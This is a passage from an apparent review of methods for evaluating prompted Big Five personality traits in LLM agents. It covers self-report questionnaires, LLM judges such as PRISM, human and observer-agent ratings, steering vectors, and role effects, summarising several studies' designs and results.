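Researchers can keep a questionnaire's coverage by turning its items into open questions. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with all 44 items of the BFI, with help from five psychology experts. They also changed the content to suit a language model. An item about generating enthusiasm, for example, became "To what extent do you use exclamation points or express strong positive emotions?" The model had to answer in one sentence that included "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and GPT-4 Turbo converted the sentence into a score from 1 to 5.

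The open format made the results steadier. Reversing the order of the options changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 16 items on the ordinary BFI, while reversing the judge's rating scale in the new system changed only 6 scores. The required explanation also prevented some mistakes. In one case the model answered "never" about disrespectful text and later "always" about respectful text, which meant the same thing.

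Still, the result is closer to a self-report than to a free-form response a user would receive. The researchers tell the model at the start of the prompt that it is about to take a personality test, and they name the behaviour they are measuring in each question. An agent can claim that it often uses exclamation marks without using any in its answer. The researchers could have tested that claim directly by counting the exclamation marks in the agent's replies to users.

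Zheng and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B at five target levels. Scores generally moved in the right direction but did not match the targets. At the lowest target level for agreeableness, scores clustered around 2 or 3. Llama 3 8B's neuroticism score fell to about 2 at the highest level, where it should have been near 5. The researchers suspect that safety training keeps the models from expressing extreme traits.

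Interviews let an agent reveal a trait through how it answers as well as what it says, for example by answering a question about parties at great length. InCharacter, a 2024 method for testing agents that play fictional characters, puts the questions in a psychological interview. *Personality Vector* adopted the format for the BFI: the model answered each question in ordinary dialogue, and a GPT model scored the answer from 1 to 5. The format was motivated partly by a finding, which *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) attributes to the same line of work, that an agent's answers on self-report scales can conflict with the personality it displays. But the interview questions are still about personality, and answering them is the agent's only task.

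### When the question leaves more room

Results were weaker when the models had less encouragement to express a trait. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 or earlier a score from 1 to 5 on one trait, with a definition of each end of the scale. They then asked the models about their preferences and opinions. Answers were limited to five sentences and were not supposed to mention personality. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes mentioned it anyway, and the researchers masked or removed those passages before scoring.

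Unlike the vignette judges, their judge could answer that it was unable to tell, and it did so for nearly half of the neuroticism texts. Where neuroticism was detectable, most of the models came across as calm even when the prompt asked for a high level. Mixtral 8x22B showed no recognisable conscientiousness in 43 per cent of the relevant texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed highly extraverted in almost half of its answers, including some for which the prompt asked for the opposite. All four models expressed openness well. GPT-4o did best overall and expressed different levels of neuroticism with only a slight bias towards calm.

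Molchanova and colleagues suggest that neuroticism is hard for language models because they cannot act on their own initiative or show emotion. The vignettes count against that explanation, since nearly every model produced convincing worry about a friend who was slow to answer an email. Differences between the tests are a more likely explanation. An unanswered email gives an anxious person something to worry about, while a question about hobbies may not. A full paragraph describing a nervous person is also a stronger prompt than a number, and five sentences leave little room to express worry. Finally, a judge that must choose a number from 1 to 5 has to score even an answer that gives no evidence of the trait either way, so the scores don't show how often that happened.

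### Word counts, classifiers, LLM judges and readers

The scorer matters as much as the question. Word counting is the oldest automatic method. The usual program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), assigns words to categories such as pronouns, positive emotion and tentativeness, and reports how often each category occurs. Researchers then look for patterns that go with a trait in human writing, such as frequent negative emotion words in people high in neuroticism. The method is transparent and gives the same answer every time, but it ignores context, so "I'm not worried" counts as a mention of worry. An agent can also raise its score by repeating its instructions. In the texts of Molchanova and colleagues, 16 per cent of the wording patterns came from the prompts.

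A trained classifier, such as Apply Magic Sauce, learns how text relates to traits from examples instead of using a fixed word list. Such a classifier can pick up combinations of cues that nobody thought to list, but its accuracy depends on how closely new text resembles the examples. If it was trained on status updates, it has a fair chance of scoring imitation status updates accurately. There is less reason to trust it on a reply about a deposit, where "claim", "dispute" and "damage" come from the subject and not from the writer's temperament.

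LLM judges can take the subject of a conversation into account. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used all three methods on the same conversations. LIWC and the classifier worked from the words alone, while the judge also received the dialogue, a description of the task, and criteria for high and low levels of each trait. With that information, a judge can in principle recognise that an apology is routine from a complaints clerk but unusual from a travel adviser.

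Human readers are the standard for the other methods, because an expressed trait is by definition what a reader infers. They are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. Molchanova and colleagues had three people rate each of 288 texts, marking traits as low, medium, high or impossible to tell. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.57 for neuroticism to 0.70 for agreeableness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

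Comparing a judge's scores with those of human readers shows where the judge can be trusted. GPT-4o, the judge in that experiment, matched the readers' categories with an F1 of 0.78 for openness but only 0.50 for neuroticism. On a scale from −2 to +2, its neuroticism scores were off by 1.77 points on average. The finding that nearly half of the neuroticism texts showed no trait therefore comes from the judge's least reliable scores. In the *LMLPA* experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of three human raters, but the answers contained words such as "often" and "never", which made them easy to score. The two judges in the vignette experiment agreed very well with each other (weighted kappa 0.86), but they might share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't show that a human reader would agree with either.

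### How a judge goes wrong

LLM judges tend to overrate well-written replies. If a reply is fluent, polite and helpful, a judge may give it a high score for staying in character even though the character is supposed to be curt. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, call this "holistic appraisal hallucination" and trace it to asking for one overall score. A judge with this bias would give a high score to an agent prompted to be agreeable even if the prompt had not changed the agent's default style.

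Seeing the personality prompt can also bias the judge. In a common set-up, the judge is given the target profile, the conversation and the reply, and asked how consistent the reply is with the profile. A judge told that the agent is "extremely talkative" may treat one friendly aside as confirmation, while a user who has never seen the prompt would not notice the trait. The vignette judges and the judge used by Molchanova and colleagues were told which trait to rate, but not whether the prompt had asked for a high or a low level.

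Some judges' accuracy also changed noticeably when Li, Wei and colleagues had them score the same replies on a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one.

### PRISM step by step

Li, Wei and colleagues built a scoring method called PRISM, which divides the judgement into three dimensions to avoid a single overall impression. They adapted the dimensions from a linguistic theory about the functions of language. Task framing is how the reply presents the purpose of the exchange, interpersonal stance is the attitude it expresses towards the other person, and linguistic style is how it is worded.

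For each dimension, the judge chooses among three labels, whose descriptions depend on the target profile. A reply is "aligned" if it shows what the profile predicts, "indeterminate" if it is mixed or generic, and "contradictory" if it shows the opposite. For example, if the dimension is interpersonal stance and the profile is high in agreeableness, an aligned reply is warm and accommodating, and a contradictory one is blunt or hard-edged. PRISM shuffles the order of the labels because an option's position sometimes affects whether a model chooses it.

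The judge doesn't write an answer. PRISM takes the log-probability *s* that the model assigns to each label and converts the three values into shares that add up to 1:

*q*(label) = exp(*s*(label)) / [exp(*s*(aligned)) + exp(*s*(indeterminate)) + exp(*s*(contradictory))]

Suppose an agent prompted to be highly agreeable sends the tenant a line of sympathy and four numbered steps. If the log-probabilities for interpersonal stance are −1 for aligned, −2 for indeterminate and −3 for contradictory, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. PRISM keeps only the first and repeats the process for the other dimensions. If task framing gets 0.40 and linguistic style gets 0.55, the final score is the average, (0.67 + 0.40 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.54. (The numbers are invented.)

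The separate scores help with diagnosis, because a developer can see that the reply was warm but treated the exchange as purely practical. They are only a rough guide, however. In a check against human raters, the raters had also marked the lowest-scoring dimension as out of character in 63 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the material.

Discarding two of the three shares loses information that anyone testing a prompted trait would want. A reply with shares of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 is bland, and one with 0.3, 0 and 0.7 is hostile, but both score 0.3. PRISM also needs the judge's internal probabilities, so Li, Wei and colleagues ran it on three open models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and used closed models such as GPT-5.4 only as plain judges, which gave one overall score from 1 to 5.

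### Opposites and near misses

The test material came mainly from *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), a collection of 100,000 dialogues that express high or low levels of each trait. Its creators trained models on it, and these models showed the intended traits more strongly on questionnaires than prompted models did. It was useful to Li, Wei and colleagues because it contains replies to the same message in several personalities.

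The judge was given an easy test and a hard one. In the easy test, it scores a reply against the reply's true profile and against the opposite profile, such as high and low openness. In the hard test, the mismatches are near misses that involve a different trait. Some keep the profile but use a reply written for another trait, and others keep the reply but change the profile.

One example begins with a message congratulating a friend on finishing a book. The high-agreeableness reply thanks the sender for their kindness and support. The near miss, written for high extraversion, also thanks the sender and proposes dinner and drinks that night. A judge given the high-agreeableness profile should score the first reply higher.

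The main measure is group accuracy, the share of cases in which the true match scores higher than every mismatch. A tie counts as a failure. The pairwise score compares the true match with one mismatch at a time and gives half credit for a tie.

| Judge | Opposites, group accuracy | Near misses, group accuracy | Near misses, pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, plain | 97.0 | 44.6 | 78.9 |
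| Gemini 3 Flash, plain | 94.9 | 40.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5, plain | 77.8 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| Human raters | 98.0 | 75.0 | 90.5 |

In the test with opposites, GPT-5.4 never preferred the wrong profile. It chose the right one in 97.0 per cent of cases, and its pairwise score of 98.5 means that the rest were all ties. This eases the worry about judges that can read the prompt, because a judge that agreed with whatever profile it saw would have scored both profiles highly.

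Near misses were much harder. GPT-5.4 put the true match clearly first in fewer than half of the cases, and asking it to consider the three dimensions before scoring raised this only to 46.6%. Ties explain part of the shortfall, since a judge limited to five whole-number scores will often give two plausible replies a 4. PRISM gives fractional scores, which seldom tie. This probably explains much of its advantage, because it leads GPT-5.4 by 24 points in group accuracy but by only 2 points in the pairwise score.

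Some of the mistakes are also debatable. Inviting a friend to dinner to thank them is kind, so a judge could reasonably rate the two replies to the book message as equally agreeable. The benchmark counts that as an error because the second reply was meant to show extraversion. The human raters, three graduate students who rated 50 groups of replies from each test, scored only 75.0 per cent. But their pairwise score of 90.5 was well above any model's, so ambiguous material doesn't explain the whole gap between humans and models.

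Current judges are good at telling whether a reply is high or low on a given trait, but much worse at telling which trait it expresses. If a developer prompts for high agreeableness and GPT-5.4 gives the replies a 5, the agent may be agreeable, or it may just be sociable or have the cheerful manner of a commercial chat model. The same weakness affects experiments in which the judge rates only the trait that the prompt targeted. In the vignettes, an agent prompted to be neurotic might also have become less agreeable and less extraverted, and the published scores would look the same. Discriminant validity is therefore a problem in text too. A judge that rates all five traits without seeing the prompt can at least show whether the targeted trait moved more than the others.

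Better judges may not remove the overlap entirely, because different traits can lead to similar wording. When Zheng and colleagues analysed 250 sets of answers from GPT-4 Turbo, they found four underlying dimensions instead of five. Openness shared a dimension with several conscientiousness items, and neuroticism shared another with most of the remaining conscientiousness items. A reader with only one short reply may be unable to tell two neighbouring traits apart.

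### From one response to a conversation

One response is enough to show that a model can express a trait. The status updates and the vignettes make it hard to argue that prompted traits exist only in questionnaire answers. A model that cannot sound anxious even about an unanswered email is unlikely to do so anywhere else, so failing such a test is informative. Passing is less informative because in most of these tests the agent writes immediately after reading its personality prompt, about itself or an imagined person, with no user who needs anything else. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn posts give only a partial picture and call for tasks that run over several turns of dialogue. The tenant may send ten messages about the lease, the photographs and the small claims court without asking how the agent feels, and an agent that is talkative in its first reply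 may not be talkative in its tenth.

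## Conversations rated by people and by observer models

In a conversation, the agent has to express its prompted trait while responding to whatever the user brings up. Zou and colleagues tested whether users still notice the trait. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and prompted each to be high or low on one trait. They then had 500 people each work with one chatbot and rate its personality afterwards.

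### One chatbot, one user

Each chatbot had one of five jobs: interviewing the participant as a recruiter, helping with a crisis at work in a public service, supporting someone in distress, planning a trip, or teaching a complex topic. For every job and trait, ten chatbots were prompted to be high in the trait and ten to be low in it. Conversations averaged eight to nine turns. The participant then rated the chatbot on a 15-item Big Five questionnaire and completed another questionnaire about using it. The chatbots rated themselves on the same 15 items and on two longer questionnaires.

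The three self-reports correlated strongly with one another (0.85 to 0.88 on average), but much less with the participants' ratings. Averaged over the three questionnaires, the correlation between self-reports and participants' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness, 0.33 for neuroticism, 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.23 for openness and 0.20 for extraversion.

Self-reports were also poor predictors of user experience. No self-reported trait correlated above 0.19 with participants' ratings of the interaction in any of the five tasks. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's personality correlated much more strongly, reaching 0.76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. The comparison is uneven, however, because the same person gave both scores within a few minutes, and someone who liked the trip plan may have rated the chatbot generously on everything.

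In the teaching task, prompting for extraversion or introversion changed the chatbots' self-ratings much more than it changed participants' ratings of them. Chatbots prompted to be extraverted rated their own extraversion at 4.79 on average, and those prompted to be introverted rated theirs at 1.29, a gap of 3.50 points. Participants rated the same two groups at 3.90 and 3.60, a gap of 0.30. The gaps for agreeableness were more similar, at 3.23 points in the self-ratings (4.86 and 1.63) and 2.67 in the participants' ratings (4.10 and 1.43).

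| Trait | Self-report gap, teaching | Human gap, teaching | Human gap, average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.23 | 2.67 | 2.42 |
| Neuroticism | 3.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Extraversion | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.87 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Openness | 3.36 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

With only ten raters per group, a gap of 0.30 could easily be due to chance. Across all five tasks, with 50 chatbots at each level, the difference was statistically significant for every trait. The prompts therefore changed what users perceived, but for four of the five traits the average change was less than one point on a five-point scale.

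### Which traits show in text

Psychologists call a trait visible, or observable, if it has clear and frequent signs in behaviour. *An English list of trait words* gives "talkative" as an example of an observable trait and "intelligent" as one that is hard to observe, and notes that people judge visible traits more accurately. In people, extraversion is the standard example of a visible trait. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites research in which raters agreed relatively well on extraversion because it is easy to observe and carries little moral judgement. In the chatbots, agreeableness was by far the easiest trait to see, well ahead of extraversion.

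The default style accounts for some of this. For any one trait, 400 of the 500 chatbots had prompts about something else, and their average rating can be roughly estimated from the published averages. For agreeableness, that estimate is 4.0, compared with 4.1 for chatbots prompted to be highly agreeable and 1.7 for those prompted to be disagreeable. Nearly the whole gap therefore came from the low prompt, because GPT-4o was already about as agreeable as participants were willing to rate it. For neuroticism, most of the gap came from the high prompt, with an estimate of 2.0 for the other chatbots, 2.8 for the high prompt and 1.8 for the low one.

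This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the table. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compared agents that had a prompted trait with agents that had none, and found clear increases in expressed openness and neuroticism but smaller ones in conscientiousness and agreeableness. The same calculation for the GPT-4o chatbots also shows the largest increases in neuroticism and openness and the smallest in agreeableness. A trait can have the largest high-low gap and still be the hardest to raise above the default. How far a trait can rise also depends on the model. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that openness was near its ceiling before any prompting.

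Some traits are also easier to show in conversation than others. A disagreeable agent can be rude on any subject, and one line is enough, such as telling a tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit that they should have read the lease. An introverted agent still has to explain the small claims court, which takes several paragraphs, and it cannot show that it would rather be alone. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) cites earlier work in which users reliably told extreme versions of extraverted and introverted chatbots apart, although a convincing introvert was difficult to create through text alone. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which users recognised both extraversion and agreeableness from wording. Extraversion can evidently show in text, but an agent busy with a task may give few signs of it.

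Conscientiousness is hard to judge for a different reason. People show it by keeping promises and meeting deadlines, which a user cannot check in nine turns, and a model that organises its answers by default will look conscientious even without being prompted to be. The trait can be easier to judge from Facebook profiles, where people display their interests and achievements. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* describes research in which strangers judged both openness and conscientiousness accurately from such profiles.

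Even the chatbots prompted to be extremely high in neuroticism averaged below the midpoint of the scale. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses anxious traits while it works on a task.

### What the weak correlations mean

Zou and colleagues conclude that self-report scales are a poor way to evaluate a chatbot's personality. One objection is that each chatbot had only one human rater, and a single stranger's impression is noisy. Noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way. If the self-reports are almost perfectly consistent, then

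observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings).

The same researchers ran another experiment that helps limit how much noise the ratings could contain. They trained GPT-4o on 80 per cent of the conversations and had it predict the participants' ratings for the rest. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77 for agreeableness, 0.52 for conscientiousness, 0.40 for neuroticism, 0.32 for openness and 0.28 for extraversion. No prediction can correlate with a set of ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability, so that square root must be at least 0.52 for conscientiousness. With perfectly reliable ratings, the correlation of 0.25 between self-report and human rating would therefore be at most 0.25 / 0.52 = 0.48. The same limit for extraversion is 0.71, so noise could explain much more of the weak correlation there. These limits are approximate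 because the test set contained only about 100 conversations.

The published correlations may also understate how well users detected a prompted trait. The spread of the scores suggests that each correlation covers all 500 chatbots, including the 400 whose prompts did not mention the trait. For the 100 whose prompts did, the correlation between prompt and human rating can be estimated by dividing half the gap between the high and low groups' mean ratings by the standard deviation of all 100 ratings. This gives about 0.8 for agreeableness, a little under 0.5 for neuroticism, 0.4 for extraversion, and 0.3 for conscientiousness and openness.

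Human self-reports do not agree very well with observers' ratings either. In the occupational version of *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, 55 participants' self-reports correlated with observers' ratings of a short task at 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness. The correlations for the other four traits in its six-trait model were not statistically reliable. By comparison, the chatbots' agreement with observers looks fairly ordinary.

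A person's self-report draws on years of behaviour that an observer never saw, which is a good reason for it to differ from the observer's rating. A chatbot's self-report has no such source. Zou and colleagues instructed the chatbot to "respond in a way that matches this description", then gave it the personality description and one questionnaire item. The chatbot did not see its conversation with the participant. Its answer mostly restated the prompt, so a correlation of 0.20 shows that the description had only a small effect on what users perceived, not that the chatbot misjudged its own behaviour. The self-report added very little because the developer already knew the description.

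### Fifteen observers for every agent

If a single rater is too noisy, a researcher can use more. Huang and Hadfi (2025) did this in *Beyond Self-Reports* with observer agents, which are language models that talk to the agent under test and then rate it. They created 100 agents on GPT-4o and used three adjectives per trait to set all five traits at once, each at a target level from 1 to 6. Every agent had 15 observers, also running on GPT-4o, with five playing relatives, five playing friends and five playing people from work.

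A separate model wrote five everyday scenarios for each pair. The agent and the observer talked until both indicated that the conversation was over. With their conversations in view, the observer then answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire about the agent. It never saw the personality description. The researchers averaged the 15 observers' scores, so each final rating drew on 75 conversations. The agents also answered the questionnaire about themselves, with the personality description in the prompt.

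To compare both kinds of rating with human judgement, Huang and Hadfi recruited 16 people, who each read five conversations and rated the agent in them. The table gives rank correlations.

| Trait | Target level and self-report | Target level and observers | Human rating and self-report | Human rating and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
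| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers recovered the target level well for every trait except openness. This is strong evidence that a prompt can affect what an agent says across many conversations, even when the prompt sets five traits at once. The weaker result for openness fits the idea that this trait is hard to see, since curiosity and imagination are largely internal.

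The comparison with human ratings is less conclusive. Observer models agreed with people better than self-reports did for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while self-reports did slightly better for conscientiousness and extraversion. With 16 raters, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The observers' scores were also closer to the human scores. For agreeableness, they were off by 0.47 points, compared with 1.19 for self-reports. Part of that advantage is probably because an agent that copies an extreme prompt gives extreme answers, which readers seldom do.

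Huang and Hadfi found that adding observers helped up to about five to seven and made little difference after that. Conscientiousness improved sharply over the first five, neuroticism took about seven to settle, and openness hardly improved at all. Because all 15 observers ran on the same model, averaging could not remove a misreading they shared. A pooled score is also a poor guide to what a user of a chat agent would notice, since a user is normally a single observer. *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?* warns that averaging can inflate observers' apparent accuracy, so it reports the accuracy of single observers.

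The agents may have been easier for the observers to rate than people would be, because people don't follow a list of 15 adjectives or write in the same style as the model judging them. When a model interviewed humans in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), its trait scores correlated with their self-reports at only 0.38 to 0.58.

### A disagreeable agent that apologises

On average, observers rated the agents 0.91 points higher in agreeableness and 0.39 points higher in conscientiousness than the agents rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to suit users' preferences biases the self-reports. A simpler explanation is that the self-reports followed the prompt while the behaviour stayed closer to GPT-4o's polite default.

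Their case study supports this. They gave an agent called Ethan the lowest possible agreeableness. When Ethan's mentor asked how to divide resources on a project, Ethan recommended sharing them evenly, worried that people might dislike changes, and apologised for not being more helpful. Ethan's self-rating for agreeableness was 1.7, but the observers' average was 3.0. Most readers would call Ethan timid rather than hostile, which fits the low extraversion and very low openness in the same prompt. With five traits to express, the model seems to have kept those compatible with being polite.

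The scenarios may have contributed too. The model that wrote them was instructed not to presume anything about the agent's personality. Yet in one published example, an agent called Ryan visits a woman called Beverly, notices the long grass outside and offers to cut it. An agent that follows this scenario has to do something kind, whatever its target level.

### Telling two agents apart

Readers may find it easier to compare two agents than to score one. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) gave two agents random target levels from 0 to 100 on all five traits and had them talk to each other for ten turns. Each trait had two topics chosen to bring it out, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism and a disagreement with a friend for agreeableness. Readers then chose which agent showed more of one trait, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They also rated how natural the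 dialogue was.

The researchers used three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B, which were well behind the best models of 2026. They compared ordinary prompting, which put the target scores into the system prompt, with several ways of changing the model more directly. One of these, a steering vector, pushes the text towards a trait by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. Their own method, FATE-5, trains a small network to turn target scores into a prompt made of numbers instead of words, and then trains the model to write more naturally. Three LLM judges scored 100 dialogues for each combination of method and model. People scored ten dialogues per method, all from Llama 3.

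| Method | Correct choices, LLM judges | Naturalness, LLM judges | Correct choices, people | Naturalness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51.3–65.3% | 39.4–54.1 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering vector | 74.3–80.3% | 2.6–21.6 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 72.7–76.3% | 39.1–45.4 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Prompting did clearly better than chance with human readers, but was far from perfect. A perfect score is unrealistic because random targets are sometimes almost equal. If both targets are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, they will be less than 10 points apart in 19 per cent of pairs. Even agents that expressed their targets exactly would be hard to tell apart in those pairs.

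The human results are reported to a tenth of a point but are less precise than that, because people rated only ten dialogues per method. About 20 people rated each dialogue, which made its average rating reliable (0.90), although individual raters agreed only moderately (0.49). But a single dialogue that everyone misread would lower a method's score by ten points, more than the 5.4-point difference between prompting and FATE-5. The small sample is also one reason that people's higher score on Llama 3 (73.3 per cent, against 63.7 per cent for LLM judges) doesn't show that they are better readers. The judges scored ten times as many dialogues, and people could also answer "I don't know", but the researchers left those answers out of the score.

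Cho and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires and found that the traits a model reports can differ widely from those it expresses in conversation. When OLMo 2 was prompted with a personality and had to answer with a single digit, its questionnaire scores closely matched the target levels, with a correlation of 0.94. In dialogue, however, judges could not tell which OLMo 2 agent had more of the trait, choosing correctly 51.3 per cent of the time. With a steering vector, the questionnaire correlation fell to 0.39, but the judges were right 80.3 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would therefore have chosen prompting, even though it had no detectable effect on OLMo 2's conversations.

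However, learning to describe a trait accurately can apparently help a model express it, at least when the model also learns from dialogues. Part of FATE-5's training teaches the model to answer questionnaires in line with its target levels. When the researchers removed that part, correct choices on Llama 3 fell from 75.3 to 51.3 per cent.

### The cost of a stronger trait

Steering vectors made the trait easy to identify but the conversation unnatural. People rated the steered dialogues 20.2 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 74.4 for the prompted ones. Cho and colleagues found the same trade-off when they adjusted their own method. Doubling the weight it gave to matching the target raised correct choices from 75.3 to 78.7 per cent but lowered naturalness from 43.0 to 32.5.

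Coherence also depends on how strongly the researcher steers the model. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) strengthened personality-related features inside a model in steps of 0, 10, 20 and 30, and found a significant loss of coherence only above 20. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a gap of about 2.1 points on a five-point scale with fluency still above 4, and steering towards high openness, conscientiousness or neuroticism improved fluency. That result came from questionnaires and questions about situations, where a model produces one answer at a time. In a dialogue, an agent's partner responds to its exaggerated replies, so small oddities can accumulate.

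Prompting is gentler, but it can still make a model less coherent. In *DIAL* (2026), prompts for personas such as "humorous", "impolite" and "evil" raised Gemma 2 9B's average persona score from 12.1 to 92.6 out of 100, while coherence fell from 98.3 to 84.2. These personas are not Big Five traits, and some are caricatures, but a prompt that puts "extremely" before each of five adjectives is similarly exaggerated.

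Users may prefer a moderate personality to a strong one, even when the text is coherent. Rahman and Desai had 150 people plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o travel assistant that was low, medium or high on all five traits (with neuroticism reversed, so that "high" meant calm). The prompts specified both the traits and a matching writing style. On a five-point scale, the median likeability score was 4.8 for the medium assistant, 4.3 for the high one and 4.0 for the low one. Participants also considered the medium assistant more intelligent than the other two. The medium and high versions did not differ significantly in enjoyment or trust.

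Because all five traits changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them was too strong. Still, a developer who strengthens a trait until every reader notices it may end up with an agent that people like less. So a small high-low gap, such as 0.7 points, might be enough if the aim was a slightly warmer tutor.

### Why the results differ

The three main experiments appear to disagree. Users of 500 chatbots noticed the prompted traits only faintly, GPT-4o observers saw them clearly, and readers of paired dialogues fell somewhere in between.

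The number of raters explains only part of this difference. By the earlier estimate, one participant's rating of conscientiousness had a reliability of at least 0.27. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging 15 such raters would raise the reliability to at least 0.85 and the correlation with self-report from 0.25 to at most about 0.44. The pooled observers' ratings correlated at 0.85 with the target level, so most of the difference must come from something else.

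The amount of text is probably part of the explanation. A participant in the experiment by Zou and colleagues saw eight or nine replies, while the pooled observers had 75 conversations to draw on. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, a study of how people judge strangers, used ten minutes of text chat after a pilot showed that five minutes gave too little information. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the paired dialogues had the least text, with about five short replies from each agent.

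Those readers also had the advantages of a topic that suited the trait they were judging and a second agent for comparison. Reading a lively agent and a reserved one side by side, they only had to notice the difference. A participant who met one chatbot had to decide how extraverted it was compared with people or chatbots in general, and most chatbots are cheerful.

The prompts also looked more effective when models rated the conversations than when people did. Huang and Hadfi don't report how well human ratings matched the target levels, but the self-reports in their study nearly matched those levels and can stand in for them. On that basis, people recovered conscientiousness at about 0.47 and neuroticism at 0.22, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for the pooled observer models. The human figures are close to those for the 500 chatbots, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the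 two experiments comes from using one human reader in one and 15 copies of GPT-4o in the other.

Extraversion is the exception. Human ratings of it correlated with self-report at 0.79 in the conversations with friends, relatives and colleagues. In the task-based experiment, the estimated correlation between the extraversion prompt and human ratings was about 0.4. Both experiments used GPT-4o, similar adjectives and one human reader per rating. The most obvious remaining difference is what the agents were doing. An agent greeting a friend at the door has more chances to be sociable than one explaining a difficult topic, but sixteen raters are too few to be sure that this explains the gap.

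## Experiments that change the role, the task or the style

To find out whether a setting weakens a prompted trait, an experimenter has to keep the model and the personality prompt fixed and change what the agent is doing. Nagao, Terao and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. They combined six personality conditions with three roles and three speaking styles, then generated 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in both English and Japanese, for a total of 1,080 dialogues in each language.

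In five of the six personality conditions, the prompt gave the agent a high level of a different Big Five trait by listing adjectives, such as "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative" for extraversion. In the sixth, it described no personality. The agent was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer in that shop. The prompt also asked it to express itself as emotionally as possible, as rationally as possible, or in no particular style. Its partner was another agent with a role but no personality. Dialogues lasted ten turns, and replies were limited to 40 words, so an agent prompted to be talkative couldn't show it by writing long replies.

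Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the agent from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits, using the dialogue but not the personality prompt. It was instructed to give a 3 when the evidence was weak.

### How much comes from the role

Nagao and colleagues measured the influence of each factor with omega squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains:

ω² = (SS_factor − df_factor × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

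SS_total is the sum of squared distances of all scores from their overall mean, and SS_factor is the part due to the factor. MS_error is the variance among dialogues with identical prompts, and df_factor is the number of independent comparisons the factor allows (two for three roles). The subtraction removes the variation expected from chance alone. An ω² of 0 means the factor explains none of the variation in scores, and 1 means it explains all of it.

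The table covers the English dialogues without a style instruction. For each trait, it compares agents prompted to be high in that trait with agents that had no personality prompt. The interaction is how much the prompt's effect depends on the role.

| Trait | Prompt | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.122 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Extraversion | 0.291 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
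| Agreeableness | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| Neuroticism | 0.926 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

How open an agent seemed depended more on its role than on its prompt. Agents seemed more open in free conversation than when buying or selling a microwave in a shop. How neurotic they seemed depended almost entirely on the prompt, so anxiety was about as recognisable in a salesperson as in a chat partner. This is surprising because users barely noticed neuroticism in the GPT-4o chatbots that Zou and colleagues tested. The newer model and the use of an LLM judge instead of human raters could both have contributed to the difference.

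A prompted trait can persist even when the role has a large effect on it. Extraversion shows this most clearly. The role changed its level considerably, but the interaction between role and prompt was zero, so the prompt added about the same amount of extraversion in every role. Persistence is less certain for conscientiousness because the interaction was larger than the separate effect of either the role or the prompt. Salespeople and customers seemed more conscientious than chat partners even without a personality prompt, which may have left the prompt less to add.

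Openness also depended on the role. When the researchers looked only at the chat role and varied the style, the openness prompt explained 0.730 of the variation, compared with 0.254 across roles. The prompt evidently worked better in free conversation than in the shop. It is less certain whether the prompt or the role mattered more. In an analysis that included all three styles, the prompt explained 0.305 of the variation and the role explained 0.247.

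The salesperson role reduced the differences between personalities. The researchers mapped the agents, placing those with similar scores on all five traits close together. Salespeople prompted for different traits formed a tight cluster, except those prompted for neuroticism. The map is only exploratory, but a developer who gives five sales agents five different personalities should expect some of them to sound alike.

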